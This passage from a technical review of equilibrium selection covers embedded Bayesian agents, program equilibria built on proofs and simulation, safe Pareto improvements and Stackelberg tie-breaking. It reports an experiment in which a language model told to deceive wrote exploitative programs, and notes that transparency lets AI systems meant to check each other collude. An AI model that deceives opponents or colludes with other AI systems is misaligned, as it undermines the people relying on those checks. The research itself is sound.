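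The shared oracle also affects which equilibrium the agents reach, and not only by breaking ties. Suppose two hunters care only about the current day and use the same mixture of programs to forecast each other's first move. Programs with 70 per cent of the weight choose Stag, programs with 20 per cent choose Hare, and the remaining 10 per cent run for ever without consulting the oracle. A reflective oracle may assign these last programs any probability of choosing Stag. If it assigns 1, each hunter expects the partner to choose Stag with probability 0.8, which is above the threshold of 3/4, so both choose Stag. If it assigns 0, the expected probability is 0.7 and both choose Hare. The hunters' programs, payoffs and prior weights are the same in both cases. The hunters then use their first-day choices as evidence to predict each other's moves on the second day.

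### Agents that also predict their own actions

The agents described so far treat their own strategy as separate from the world they are learning about. Meulemans and colleagues study *embedded* Bayesian agents, whose hypotheses describe whole universes that include the agent itself. Such an agent predicts its own actions as well as its observations. It treats each action as evidence about which universe it is in, so it chooses according to evidential decision theory. If the other players resemble it under some of its hypotheses, its own choice is evidence about theirs.

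To describe where such agents end up, Meulemans and colleagues define an *embedded equilibrium*. It requires a probability distribution *q* over possible universes, known to all the players, which describes how their behaviour might be related. Each player's strategy must be a best response when the player evaluates actions as follows:

- For an action that the player sometimes takes, the others behave as they actually do.
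- For an action that the player never takes, the others behave as *q* predicts, given that the player has taken it.

In an embedded equilibrium, a player who considers an unusual action may conclude that the others would be acting differently too, whereas an ordinary Nash equilibrium holds the others' behaviour fixed.

In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used above, each player gets 2 if both cooperate. If *q* implies that a player who defects would find the partner defecting too, defecting yields only 1, so mutual cooperation is an embedded equilibrium. It is not a Nash equilibrium, and no mediator can make it a correlated equilibrium.

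The result depends on *q*, which comes from outside the agents. Let *c* be the probability under *q* that the partner cooperates if the player does, and *d* the probability that the partner cooperates if the player defects. When both cooperate, switching to defection appears to be worth 3*d* + (1 − *d*) = 1 + 2*d*, which is no better than the current payoff of 2 if *d* is at most 1/2. When both defect, switching to cooperation appears to be worth 2*c*, which is no better than the current payoff of 1 if *c* is at most 1/2.

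| | *d* at most 1/2 | *d* above 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| *c* at most 1/2 | both cooperate, or both defect | both defect |
| *c* above 1/2 | both cooperate | neither |

Cooperation doesn't even require a belief that the players are similar. If *c* and *d* are both 0.3, the player's action carries no information about the partner's, yet mutual cooperation is still an embedded equilibrium. This is because a player who considers defecting replaces the partner's actual cooperation with a forecast that the partner has only a 30 per cent chance of cooperating.

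In the stag hunt, both choosing Stag is an embedded equilibrium under every *q*, because a player who switches to Hare gets 3 instead of 4 whatever the partner does. Both choosing Hare is an embedded equilibrium only if *q* gives the partner at most a 75 per cent chance of choosing Stag when the player does. Hunters who are sure that they are alike therefore both choose Stag, which is the payoff-dominant equilibrium. The same belief doesn't help in the battle of the sexes, where two players fail to coordinate if both insist on their favourite or both give way.

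### The twin prisoner's dilemma

Meulemans and colleagues also show how embedded agents could learn to cooperate. Two identical agents play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly but care only about the current round, so the threat of future punishment doesn't affect their choices. They don't know that they are identical. Each assigns prior probability *α* to the partner using exactly the same strategy, and 1 − *α* to the partner's strategy being an independent draw from the same prior over deterministic strategies.

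If the partner is independent, defecting earns 1 more than cooperating whatever the partner does (3 instead of 2, or 1 instead of 0). If the partner is identical, cooperating earns 1 more, because both agents get 2 instead of 1. An agent therefore cooperates when it thinks the partner is more likely than not to be identical.

The agents' moves always match, which is evidence for the first hypothesis. Let *m* be the prior probability that a randomly drawn strategy would have produced the moves so far. If the agents are identical, one draw has to fit these moves, which has probability *m*. If they are independent, two draws have to fit, which has probability *m*². By Bayes' rule, the probability that they are identical is

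*αm* / (*αm* + (1 − *α*)*m*²) = *α* / (*α* + (1 − *α*)*m*).

This is above 1/2 exactly when *α* is greater than *m*/(1 + *m*). Before the first round, *m* is 1, so an agent cooperates at once only if *α* is above 1/2. Otherwise both defect, and *m* falls as the moves rule out strategies that would have cooperated by then. It can't fall below the prior probability that a strategy always defects against defection. If that probability is 0.25, the threshold for eventual cooperation is 0.25/1.25 = 0.2.

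The table shows an example in which *m* falls to 0.6 after one round of mutual defection and 0.4 after two.

| Rounds of mutual defection | *m* | Probability of being identical if *α* = 0.3 | Probability of being identical if *α* = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| Limit | 0.25 | – | 0.41 |

Agents with *α* = 0.3 defect twice and then cooperate forever, since further matching moves can only strengthen their belief that they are identical. Agents with *α* = 0.15 are also identical to each other, but they defect forever. They never become convinced that they are identical, because once only strategies that always defect remain, both hypotheses predict the same moves. At exactly *α* = 0.2, the probability that agents assign to being identical approaches 1/2 without exceeding it, so they also defect.

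Both outcomes satisfy the grain-of-truth condition, and Meulemans and colleagues acknowledge that the prior is important in determining which equilibrium is reached. If embedded agents start with independent beliefs about themselves and others, they behave like Kalai and Lehrer's players and approach an ordinary Nash equilibrium.

Agents can also cooperate without predicting themselves. In a variant, Meulemans and colleagues give ordinary Bayesian agents a prior weight of *α* on an environment in which the partner copies their move in the same round. The threshold for cooperation is the same, but these agents cooperate because they mistakenly believe their choice causes the partner's. In both cases, the weight on matching behaviour produces the cooperation, and self-prediction only gives a better reason for that weight.

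### The argument from simplicity

Meulemans and colleagues argue that *α* should be large. A universe with two identical agents takes about half as many bits to describe as one with two different agents of similar complexity, and a prior based on Occam's razor gives simpler universes more weight.

This argument is weaker than it looks. Suppose describing one agent takes 100 bits. A universe with two copies of that agent then has a weight of about 2⁻¹⁰⁰, while a universe that pairs it with one particular different agent has a weight of only about 2⁻²⁰⁰. But there may be up to 2¹⁰⁰ different agents to pair with the first, so together these universes can weigh as much as the one with two copies. The prior in the twin prisoner's dilemma already reflects the difference in description length, since it counts a strategy's weight once for identical agents and twice for independent ones, whatever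 the value of *α*.

*α* depends on how many more bits the description language takes to state that the second agent is a copy than to state that it is a separate agent. Suppose the threshold for cooperation is 0.2. If the first statement takes one bit more, the odds are 1 to 2 and *α* is 1/3, which is enough for cooperation. If it takes three bits more, the odds are 1 to 8 and *α* is 1/9, which is too low.

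Meulemans and colleagues prove that under any such simplicity prior, an agent's beliefs about itself and about the rest of the universe are not independent, whichever language one uses. But the dependence may be too weak to pass a given threshold. They also acknowledge that fixing the prior this way replaces an arbitrary choice of beliefs with an arbitrary choice of language.

### Dogmatic beliefs

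In all these examples, the agents know their own payoffs. If they also have to learn their payoffs, far more outcomes become possible. Meulemans and colleagues prove that for any environment and any deterministic strategies, there are beliefs under which every agent responds optimally and never observes anything that contradicts its beliefs.

The proof uses *dogmatic* beliefs, an idea from earlier work by Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter. An agent with such beliefs is convinced that any departure from its current strategy would be disastrous, so it never departs and never finds out that it is wrong. For example, one hunter might choose Stag forever while the other chooses Hare. The first gets 0 every day but stays with Stag because it believes Hare would also give 0. This is not an equilibrium of the stag hunt, because a hunter who knew that Hare gives 3 would switch.

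Embedded agents may be even more vulnerable to such traps. An ordinary agent is trapped only if it believes that a departure would cause a disaster, but an embedded agent may also take its own departure as evidence that it lives in a bad universe. Meulemans and colleagues suggest adapting Thompson sampling to embedded agents but consider safe exploration an open problem.

### Precomputed consistency

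Embedded agents also face the grain of truth problem, because their hypotheses must include universes that contain agents like themselves. Meulemans and colleagues give two solutions, one using reflective oracles and the other using a new oracle, the *reflective universal inductor*. It answers questions about the predictions of a single mixture over all programs, including programs that query the oracle itself.

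The new oracle does not assign actions to programs that never halt, which removes one source of arbitrariness. But it requires all agents that use it to have the same prior, and they can plan only a limited number of steps ahead. The prior and the oracle, which Wyeth and colleagues chose separately, thus become a single choice for all agents.

Both constructions require all the agents to share one oracle. Meulemans and colleagues call the result a form of "precomputed consistency", because the oracle's answers come from a fixed point that exists before the agents meet. They leave finding agents that can reach consistent predictions without such an oracle to future work.

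### Agents with limited computing power

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) avoids oracles by requiring less of its agents. The agents face a series of decisions and consider hypotheses, each of which pairs a recommended action with a promised reward. A rational agent in this sense keeps testing every hypothesis it can compute efficiently and follows those that deliver the promised reward.

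This rules out some results but doesn't select an equilibrium. In the stag hunt, the hypothesis that recommends Hare and promises 3 is always right, so a hunter can't end up averaging less than 3. But Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer prove a folk theorem for their agents: roughly, for any outcome that gives each player more than the player could secure alone, some such agents end up there. In the prisoner's dilemma, this includes mutual cooperation. Which outcome a group reaches depends on details that the definition of rationality leaves open, such as when each agent tests each hypothesis.

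## Agents that read each other's code

Agents can use a reflective oracle to learn how the others will behave. Agents that are computer programs could instead learn this by reading each other's source code. In a *program game*, each player submits a program, which receives the other players' programs as input and chooses an action in an ordinary game. A *program equilibrium* is a Nash equilibrium of the program game, so no player can gain by submitting a different program.

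*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) shows that this makes cooperation possible in a prisoner's dilemma played only once. Suppose, as before, that each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Both players submit the same program, which cooperates if the other player's program is identical to it and defects otherwise. The two copies cooperate, and each player gets 2. If one player submits a different program, the other player's program defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1.

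However, mutual defection is still an equilibrium. If one player submits a program that always defects, the other can do no better than submit the same. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) prove more generally that every pure equilibrium of the original game is also a program equilibrium.

### A folk theorem for programs

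Tennenholtz's construction works for any game. The players need an outcome to aim for and a way to punish each player, meaning strategies for the others that keep that player's best possible payoff as low as they can. This lowest level is the player's *threat point*. Everyone then submits the same program, which works as follows:

1. It compares each of the other programs with its own text.
2. If they all match, it plays its part in the agreed outcome.
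3. If one player's program differs, it plays its part in punishing that player.

A player who deviates alone gets at most their threat point, so nobody gains by deviating from an outcome that gives everyone at least that much. With two players, no equilibrium can give a player less than their threat point, because each could submit a program that ignores the other's and secures it. Tennenholtz concludes that a pair of payoffs is possible in program equilibrium exactly when independent mixed strategies can produce it and it gives each player at least their threat point.

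In the battle of the sexes, the threat point is 2/3 for each player. A program designed to have both players choose A gives payoffs of (2,1) and would punish the second player by choosing A with probability 2/3. Swapping A and B gives an equally stable program with payoffs of (1,2).

In the stag hunt, the threat point is 3. If the hunters choose Stag with probabilities *p* and *q*, the first expects 3 + *p*(4*q* − 3) and the second expects 3 + *q*(4*p* − 3). Both expect at least 3 if *p* and *q* are both 3/4 or more, or if both are zero. The game has three equilibria when the hunters can't read each other's code and infinitely many when they can. In one of the new equilibria, both choose Stag 90 per cent of the time and expect 3.54. Each hunter would prefer to always choose Stag, but that would require submitting a different program, which triggers the punishment.

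Comparing texts also makes these equilibria fragile. Oesterheld points out in the AXRP interview with Filan (2026) that an extra space in one program would make both defect. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) notes that versions written in C++ and Python would also defect against each other. The players therefore have to agree on an exact text as well as on an outcome.

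### Cooperation by proof

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) replaces the comparison of texts with a search for proofs. Its program FairBot cooperates if it can prove, in a standard formal system for arithmetic, that the other program will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. As long as the formal system proves only truths, no program can exploit FairBot, because it cooperates only with programs that cooperate with it.

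Two FairBots always cooperate with each other. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look self-consistent, since in the first case each would be right to expect the other to cooperate, and in the second there would be no cooperation to prove. They cooperate because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem, which states that if a formal system can prove "if *C* is provable, then *C* is true", it can prove *C* itself. Let *C* be the statement that both FairBots cooperate. Anyone can verify from the code that a proof of *C* would make both cooperate, so the theorem applies, which means that a proof of *C* exists and both programs find it.

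This looks like circular reasoning, but the proof of Löb's theorem shows why it is valid. It uses a sentence Ψ that is equivalent to "if Ψ is provable, then *C*". Logicians can construct such sentences by a standard technique. In outline, following Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*:

1. Suppose Ψ is provable. The formal system can then also prove that Ψ is provable, and the two together give a proof of *C*.
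2. If *C* is provable, both programs find the proof and cooperate, so *C* is true.
3. Steps 1 and 2 establish that if Ψ is provable, then *C*. This is equivalent to Ψ, so Ψ now has a proof.
4. By step 1, *C* has a proof too, and both programs cooperate.

Mutual defection is not a second solution, because it would require that no proof of cooperation exist. Barasz and colleagues extend this result to all programs whose actions depend only on whether certain statements about the opponent's behaviour are provable. Any two of these programs have exactly one possible outcome, which depends on their logical formulas and not on how their code is written.

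Agents that use a reflective oracle to copy each other's probability of cooperating can settle at any probability from 0 to 1. *Prediction Based Robust Cooperation* describes the loss of Löbian cooperation as a drawback of replacing proofs with reflective oracles.

### The action that needs a proof

Provability leaves only one outcome, but the programmer determines which one by choosing which action requires a proof. Barasz and colleagues remark that FairBot favours mutual cooperation over mutual defection because it requires a proof in order to cooperate. Critch and colleagues study a version of FairBot that considers only proofs up to some length, called DUPOC ("defect unless proof of cooperation"). They also reverse the requirement in CUPOD ("cooperate unless proof of defection"), which cooperates unless it proves that the opponent will defect. A proof that two CUPODs both defect would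 make both defect, so by Löb's theorem such a proof exists. If the length limit is large enough, they find it and defect.

| Program | Outcome against a copy |
|---|---|
| Cooperates only if it proves that the opponent cooperates (DUPOC) | both cooperate |
| Defects only if it proves that the opponent defects (CUPOD) | both defect |
| Cooperates only if it proves that its own cooperation implies the opponent's | both cooperate |
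| Defects only if it proves that its own cooperation implies the opponent's defection | both defect |
| Copies the opponent's probability, using a reflective oracle | any probability of cooperating |

These results surprise even specialists. Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what DUPOC does against a copy of itself. After about five minutes of discussion in small groups, around 95 per cent wrongly guessed that the proof search would fail and the program would defect. Two copies of CUPOD do defect against each other, even though CUPOD seems kinder because it never defects against a cooperator.

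Two DUPOCs form a program equilibrium, but two CUPODs don't. A player who replaces CUPOD with a program that always cooperates gets a payoff of 2 instead of 1, because the remaining CUPOD then finds no proof of defection and cooperates. Well-informed designers would therefore not both submit CUPOD. But Critch and colleagues argue that it makes little sense to assume equilibrium when designers can't foresee what their programs will do.

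Suppose each program in the battle of the sexes has a default action, and plays the alternative only if it can prove that the opponent will play it too. The choice of default action then determines who does better.

| First player's default | Second player's default | Result | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | both play B | 1, 2 |
| B | B | both play A | 2, 1 |
| A | B | both keep to their defaults | 0, 0 |
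| B | A | both keep to their defaults | 0, 0 |

If the defaults match, Löb's theorem leads both programs to play the alternative. If the first player's default is A and the second's is B, neither program finds a proof. Suppose the first did find a proof that the second plays B. Swapping the two players and the two actions throughout would turn it into an equally long proof that the first plays A. But the first program plays B once it finds its proof, so the formal system would have proved something false. Both programs therefore play their defaults and miscoordinate, even though each would have switched if it had found a proof.

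Duclaux and colleagues use this kind of argument, which they call transposition, to settle what happens when DUPOC meets CUPOD, a question that Critch and colleagues had left open. Neither program finds a proof, so DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates. The argument needs a formal system that treats the two actions alike, so Duclaux and colleagues specify one in full. They also check their results in Lean, which verifies every step by computer.

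### Cooperation by simulation

Proofs about a large neural network may be impossible to find in practice, as Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*. A program could simulate its opponent instead, but two programs that simulate each other never halt. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, avoids this with a program that cooperates with a small probability *ε*. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent's response to it and copies that response.

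When two copies meet, each simulation may start another inside it, but every level has a chance *ε* of ending the chain. The innermost program then cooperates, and each level above copies it. If the two programs cooperate with probabilities *p* and *q*, they must satisfy

*p* = *ε* + (1 − *ε*)*q* and *q* = *ε* + (1 − *ε*)*p*.

For any positive *ε*, however small, the only solution is *p* = *q* = 1. At *ε* = 0, the equations reduce to *p* = *q*, the rule of copying the opponent's probability, so every value is a solution. If the programs instead defected outright with probability *ε*, the only solution would be *p* = *q* = 0.

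The pair is also an equilibrium if *ε* is at most 1/2. Someone who always defects against this program gets 3 with probability *ε* and 1 otherwise, or 1 + 2*ε* on average, which is then no better than the 2 from cooperating.

Programs of this kind can end the chain of simulations with different actions. Suppose that in the battle of the sexes the first player's program plays A outright 10 per cent of the time, the second's plays B outright 10 per cent of the time, and otherwise each copies its simulation of the other. The first then plays A with probability 0.53 and the second with probability 0.47. Because each runs its own simulation with its own random draws, they match only about half the time, and each has an expected payoff of 0.75. If the second player lowers its 10 per cent to 1 per cent, both play A more than 90 per cent of the time, and the expected payoffs become 1.67 for the first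 player and 0.85 for the second. The probability of acting outright, which is included to make the programs halt, therefore also determines which player has the higher expected payoff.

With three players, each program would have to simulate two others, and for small *ε* the number of simulations would grow uncontrollably. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which the programs use to agree on how deep the simulations go. The programs can then simulate a whole repeated game and respond to its history, which lets them support any feasible outcome that gives every player more than their threat point. This range of equilibria is as wide as in Tennenholtz's theorem, so the outcome depends on the policy that the designers write into the programs. Cooper and colleagues also prove that simulation can't support all of these equilibria without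 shared randomness.

### The designers' problem

If designers work separately, their programs have to be compatible. In *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, Oesterheld (2022) tests this for four programs in the prisoner's dilemma. They are FairBot, PrudentBot (a variant of FairBot that defects against unconditional cooperators), the simulation-based program, and the program that looks for a proof that its own cooperation implies the opponent's. With suitable parameters, every pair of them cooperates and forms an equilibrium. The program that cooperates only with exact copies is incompatible with all four. Designers who want to cooperate therefore don't need to agree on the same program text or even the same method.

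That success depends on both designers wanting the same outcome. Barasz and colleagues list games with several good equilibria as an open problem. They observe that the natural counterparts of FairBot turn such a game into a coordination or bargaining problem but provide no way to resolve it.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) gives an example in which two people each have an AI assistant arrange a meeting between them. Slot 1 is worth (3,1), slot 2 is worth (1,3), slot 3 is worth (1,1), and failing to agree is worth nothing. Each person thinks the other's program will probably demand its owner's favourite slot but give way to a program that always insists, so each submits a program that always insists. The assistants choose different slots, and the meeting doesn't happen. The programs can read each other's code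 perfectly, but only after the two people have made incompatible commitments.

### Safe Pareto improvements

Designers who can't agree on an equilibrium may still be able to agree to change the game. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria*, call equilibrium selection "an unsolved and probably unsolvable problem" and look for changes that help however it is resolved. A *safe Pareto improvement*, a concept they introduced in 2022, replaces a game with one whose outcome is certain to be at least as good for everyone and better for someone. To compare the two games, they make two assumptions about the players or the delegates who play for them:

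- They never use an action that is always worse than another, so removing such an action doesn't affect how they play.
- They play games of the same form in the same way. Two games have the same form if one becomes the other when we rename the actions and rescale each player's payoffs, multiplying them by a positive number and adding a constant.

In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) analyze a version of the game of Chicken. Two players each choose Dare or Swerve. The second player can also choose Concede, which gives the first player a payoff of 8 and the second player 0. Swerve is always better than Concede for the second player, so by the first assumption nobody expects Concede.

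Before playing, the two players sign a binding agreement. Each will choose the word "Dare" or "Swerve" as a token, and the pair of tokens will determine what they do in the real game and how much the first player pays the second.

| Tokens | Payoffs in the original game | New payoffs | What the players do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dare, Dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 | both Dare with probability 5/12, otherwise both Swerve |
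| Dare, Swerve | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | second concedes, first pays 3 |
| Swerve, Dare | 1, 5 | 3, 5 | second concedes, first pays 5 |
| Swerve, Swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | second concedes, first pays 4 |

Every new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so the token game has the same equilibria as the original game without Concede, including a mixed one in which each player dares with probability 1/6. If the players choose tokens as they would have chosen actions, the new outcome is better than the old one whichever equilibrium they play, and even if they crash.

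A player who expects to dare while the other swerves expects a payoff of 5, so they would refuse an agreement to accept (4,4) in every case, even though it would prevent crashes. The token game keeps a bad outcome for two Dares because removing it would change the players' incentives, and they could no longer be sure that they would play as before.

The second assumption is weaker than a selection rule, but it still restricts which rules the players can follow. Payoff dominance and risk dominance both satisfy it, since rescaling a player's payoffs changes neither comparison. The improvement is safe only if the players reach corresponding equilibria in both games. An arbitrary reflective oracle may not ensure this, so delegates who would have reached (5,1) in the original game might crash in the token game and get −2 each.

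Some games also allow no safe improvement. In the battle of the sexes, the two pure equilibria already give the players the largest possible total, 3, so a safe improvement would have to leave both unchanged. A rescaling that leaves two different payoffs unchanged must leave all of them unchanged, so the game would not change. Sauerberg and Oesterheld therefore also allow contracts with outsiders, who buy a security whose value depends on the tokens. They prove that safe improvements then exist in almost every game in which the players' total payoff varies. Even committing to destroy some of one's own payoff can make new improvements possible, because it helps preserve the game's form. In their experiments on randomly generated games, the extensions, especially payments between players, produced substantially more and larger improvements than earlier methods.

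A game may have several safe improvements, which creates a new selection problem. In the Chicken example, another agreement could turn each payoff *v* into 0.6*v* + 2.4 for the first player and 0.6*v* + 2 for the second, and a third could swap the two formulas. Both are feasible and safe, but whatever happens, the first player gets 0.4 more under the former and the second player gets 0.4 more under the latter.

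DiGiovanni and colleagues offer a partial solution using programs that renegotiate. Each program works out what the players' default programs would do. If the result is inefficient and both renegotiating programs name the same improvement on it, they switch to that improvement. Under certain assumptions about the players' beliefs, including that nobody will punish a willingness to renegotiate, each player prefers a program that secures at least their lowest payoff among the efficient outcomes. In the meeting example, that is 1 each, which the assistants can reach by switching to slot 3. Being willing to accept this payoff doesn't expose a player to a worse deal, however aggressively the other bargains. DiGiovanni and colleagues also prove that no higher payoff can be guaranteed, so the players may still fail to agree on anything better.

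### Language models that read and write programs

People have played program games in online tournaments, often with crude programs. Oesterheld recalls in the interview with Filan that many programs in a tournament around 2014 looked for particular words in the opponent's code. The winning program, as he remembers it, contained such words and defected anyway.

In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested whether language models can do better. They first gave twelve models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time with comments and class names removed, and 84 per cent with every name replaced by a meaningless string. Mistral Small improved from 40 to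 80 per cent on the original code when it could reason step by step. The models made more mistakes on strategies that randomize.

This shows that models available in 2025 could follow the logic of a strategy, and newer models are much stronger. But the task was easier than reading code in a program game, because the opponent always cooperated. The models never had to predict a program that was itself predicting another program.

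In a second experiment, the model Kimi K2 wrote the programs. Two agents each submitted a Python program that could read the other program's code, and the two programs played ten rounds of a game. The agents then saw each other's code and rewrote their own, ten times in all, and the researchers repeated this ten times for each pairing. The games were the repeated prisoner's dilemma and a game of collecting coins on a grid. Some agents were told only to maximize their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting the opponent, and others to deceive where it helped.

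The objective in the agents' instructions strongly affected what they wrote. The cooperative agents mostly wrote defences against exploitation, and they used direct imitation the most. The deceptive agents attempted exploitation most often and were the only ones to use feints, but they did not score substantially more than their opponents. Since all the agents used the same model, these differences suggest that designers can influence the outcome through instructions, without writing any code themselves. But with only one model, the experiment doesn't show whether programs written by different models would be compatible.

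### How much transparency is enough

Real agents may see only part of each other's workings. Duclaux and colleagues model this by giving each program a probability distribution over what the opponent's program might be, instead of its exact code. In their experiments on the prisoner's dilemma, more transparency increased both the cooperation that equilibria could sustain and the cooperation that emerged in an evolutionary model, where successful programs become more common. The researchers see this as a danger when AI systems are supposed to check each other, since cooperation between them would then be collusion.

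Todorov, ten Napel and Müller (2026), in *Parametric Open Source Games*, replace programs with adjustable numbers, which makes transparency a matter of degree. Each player chooses a number *θ*, and the probability that player *i* cooperates is

*p*ᵢ = *σ*(*θ*ᵢ + *γθ*ⱼ),

where *θ*ⱼ is the other player's number and *σ* is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. The coupling *γ* measures how strongly each player's behaviour responds to the other's number. Both players start near *θ* = 0, where they cooperate half the time, and repeatedly adjust their own number in the direction that raises their own payoff.

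In the stag hunt, with Stag as the cooperative action, a hunter who raises *θ* slightly becomes more likely to choose Stag. Against a partner who chooses Stag half the time, this costs 1 per unit of added probability, since Stag pays 2 on average and Hare pays 3. But the partner also becomes more likely to choose Stag, by *γ* times as much. Each unit of this is worth 2 to the hunter, who gains 4 from it when choosing Stag and nothing when choosing Hare. Raising *θ* therefore pays if 2*γ* is greater than 1, so the threshold is *γ* = 1/2. The general formula is

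*γ*\* = (*T* + *P* − *R* − *S*) / (*R* + *T* − *P* − *S*),

where *R* is the payoff from mutual cooperation, *P* from mutual defection, *T* from defecting alone and *S* from cooperating alone. The prisoner's dilemma used here has the same threshold of 1/2.

With no coupling, the hunters move towards Hare, the risk-dominant equilibrium. With coupling above the threshold, they move towards Stag. The modeller therefore selects the equilibrium by choosing *γ*, at least for players who start near the midpoint. The formula gives only the initial direction, and Todorov and colleagues use a separate test to check whether the end point is an equilibrium.

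In another experiment, the players learned the coupling along with their own numbers, using a small neural network. When the coupling started above the threshold, the players reached high payoffs. When it started at zero, they did not reliably learn to cooperate, even though the network could represent cooperation.

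## Tie-breaking when a follower is indifferent

In a program game, both players commit to their programs at the same time, whereas in a *Stackelberg game* only one player commits. This player, the *leader*, announces a strategy, which may be mixed, and the other player, the *follower*, sees the announced probabilities and responds. Although the follower knows the leader's strategy, an equilibrium must still be chosen, because the follower may have more than one best response, and the leader's best commitment often creates such a tie.

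### A commitment that creates a tie

Suppose the leader chooses between U and D and the follower between L and R. The leader's payoff comes first.

| | Follower plays L | Follower plays R |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays U | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Leader plays D | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

If both chose simultaneously, the leader would play U, which is better whatever the follower does, so the follower would play L. (U, L) is the only Nash equilibrium, and it gives the leader 2.

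Now suppose the leader commits to U with probability *p*. The follower expects *p* from L and 1 − *p* from R, so R is better when *p* is below 1/2. As long as the follower plays R, the leader expects 3 + *p*, so it wants *p* as high as possible. At *p* = 1/2, the follower is indifferent and gets 1/2 either way, but the leader gets 3.5 if the follower plays R and only 1.5 if the follower plays L.

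Such ties are common, as Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026) show in *Pure or Unstable*. For any given follower response, the leader's expected payoff is linear in the probabilities the leader commits to, so it is highest at a corner of the region where the follower is willing to give that response. A corner is either a pure commitment or a point where the follower is indifferent. Bulinski and colleagues prove that almost every game has exactly one best commitment. If it is pure, the follower has a single best response to it. If it is mixed, the follower has another best response that leaves the leader strictly worse off. If we kept the follower's payoffs from the game above and drew the leader's four payoffs independently and uniformly from the same range, the best commitment would be mixed about 40 per cent of the time.

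### Strong and weak Stackelberg equilibrium

In a *strong Stackelberg equilibrium*, the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour, and the leader chooses the best commitment on that assumption. In a *weak Stackelberg equilibrium*, the follower breaks ties against the leader. The game above has a strong equilibrium, in which the leader commits to playing U with probability 1/2 and gets 3.5.

This game has no weak equilibrium. A leader who expects the follower to play L at the tie should choose a probability slightly below 1/2, where the follower strictly prefers R. But 0.499 is better than 0.49, and 0.4999 is better still, so no commitment is best. The same problem arises if the follower plays R at the tie with any probability below 1. A modeller who requires a best commitment to exist must therefore assume that the follower breaks the tie in the leader's favour.

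### Why the favourable assumption is usually harmless

The usual defence of strong equilibrium is that the leader can make the follower strictly prefer the response the leader wants while giving up almost no payoff. In the example, committing to U with probability 0.49 gives the follower 0.51 from R and 0.49 from L, and the leader still gets 3.49. *Game-Theoretic Malware Detection* (2020) uses this argument to call the assumption that ties break in the leader's favour "essentially without loss of generality".

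*Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2004) supports this defence by proving that the leader's equilibrium payoffs form an interval, which is a single number in almost all games. In those games, the leader can get as close as they like to the strong equilibrium payoff however the follower breaks ties. The claim that the leader can get almost 3.5 therefore holds under any tie-breaking rule, but the claim that the leader commits to exactly 1/2 depends on the rule.

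However, a leader who stays very close to the tie depends on the follower never making even a small mistake. At *p* = 0.49, a follower who plays L loses only 0.02, but the leader's payoff falls from 3.49 to 1.49. *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria* (Gan, Han and colleagues, 2023) therefore assumes that the follower may choose any response that loses them less than some amount *δ*, and that the leader gets the worst of these. If *δ* is 0.1, the leader in the example should choose *p* = 0.45, which guarantees 3.45. The paper proves that a best commitment always exists under this definition. It might not exist if the follower could also choose responses that lose them exactly *δ*.

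The leader's loss from this safety margin depends on the *inducibility gap*, the largest margin by which the leader can make any chosen response better for the follower than all the others. With payoffs scaled between 0 and 1, Gan and colleagues prove that the leader loses at most *δ* divided by this gap if *δ* is smaller than the gap. They also construct a game in which the strong equilibrium commitment does at least 1/4 worse than the robust one against a follower who makes such mistakes.

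*Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (2019) measured how much payoff the leader loses by using robust solutions in randomly generated games, with follower payoffs between −1 and 1. For margins up to 0.001, the leader received 100 per cent of what it would get under favourable tie-breaking. This fell to 97 to 98 per cent at a margin of 0.01 and 61 to 79 per cent at 0.1. Exact ties therefore mattered little in these games, but protecting against larger mistakes substantially reduced the leader's payoff.

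### Followers who cannot be nudged

The leader can't break a tie if the follower's payoffs from two responses are always identical. Suppose we change the example so that the follower gets 1 when the leader plays U and 0 when the leader plays D, whatever the follower does. The leader still prefers U, but no commitment can make R strictly better than L for the follower. The leader gets 4 if the follower plays R, 2 if the follower plays L, and possibly anything in between if the follower randomizes.

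Such games are rare if payoffs come from a random draw, but modellers choose payoffs with more structure. For example, Bulinski and colleagues study followers who care only about whether their payoff reaches some threshold. Consider one instance of a game they use:

| | Follower plays L | Follower plays R |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays U | 1, 1 | 5, 0 |
| Leader plays D | 2, 1 | 3, 2 |

A follower who maximizes their payoff is indifferent when the leader plays each action half the time, and the leader can get almost 4. A follower who is satisfied with any payoff of at least 1 always finds L acceptable, but finds R acceptable only if the leader is certain to play D. If the leader commits to D, this follower is indifferent, and the leader gets 3 if the follower chooses R and 2 if the follower chooses L. The leader can't break the tie in favor of R, because any chance of U makes the follower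 choose L.

### How much a leader can lose: security games

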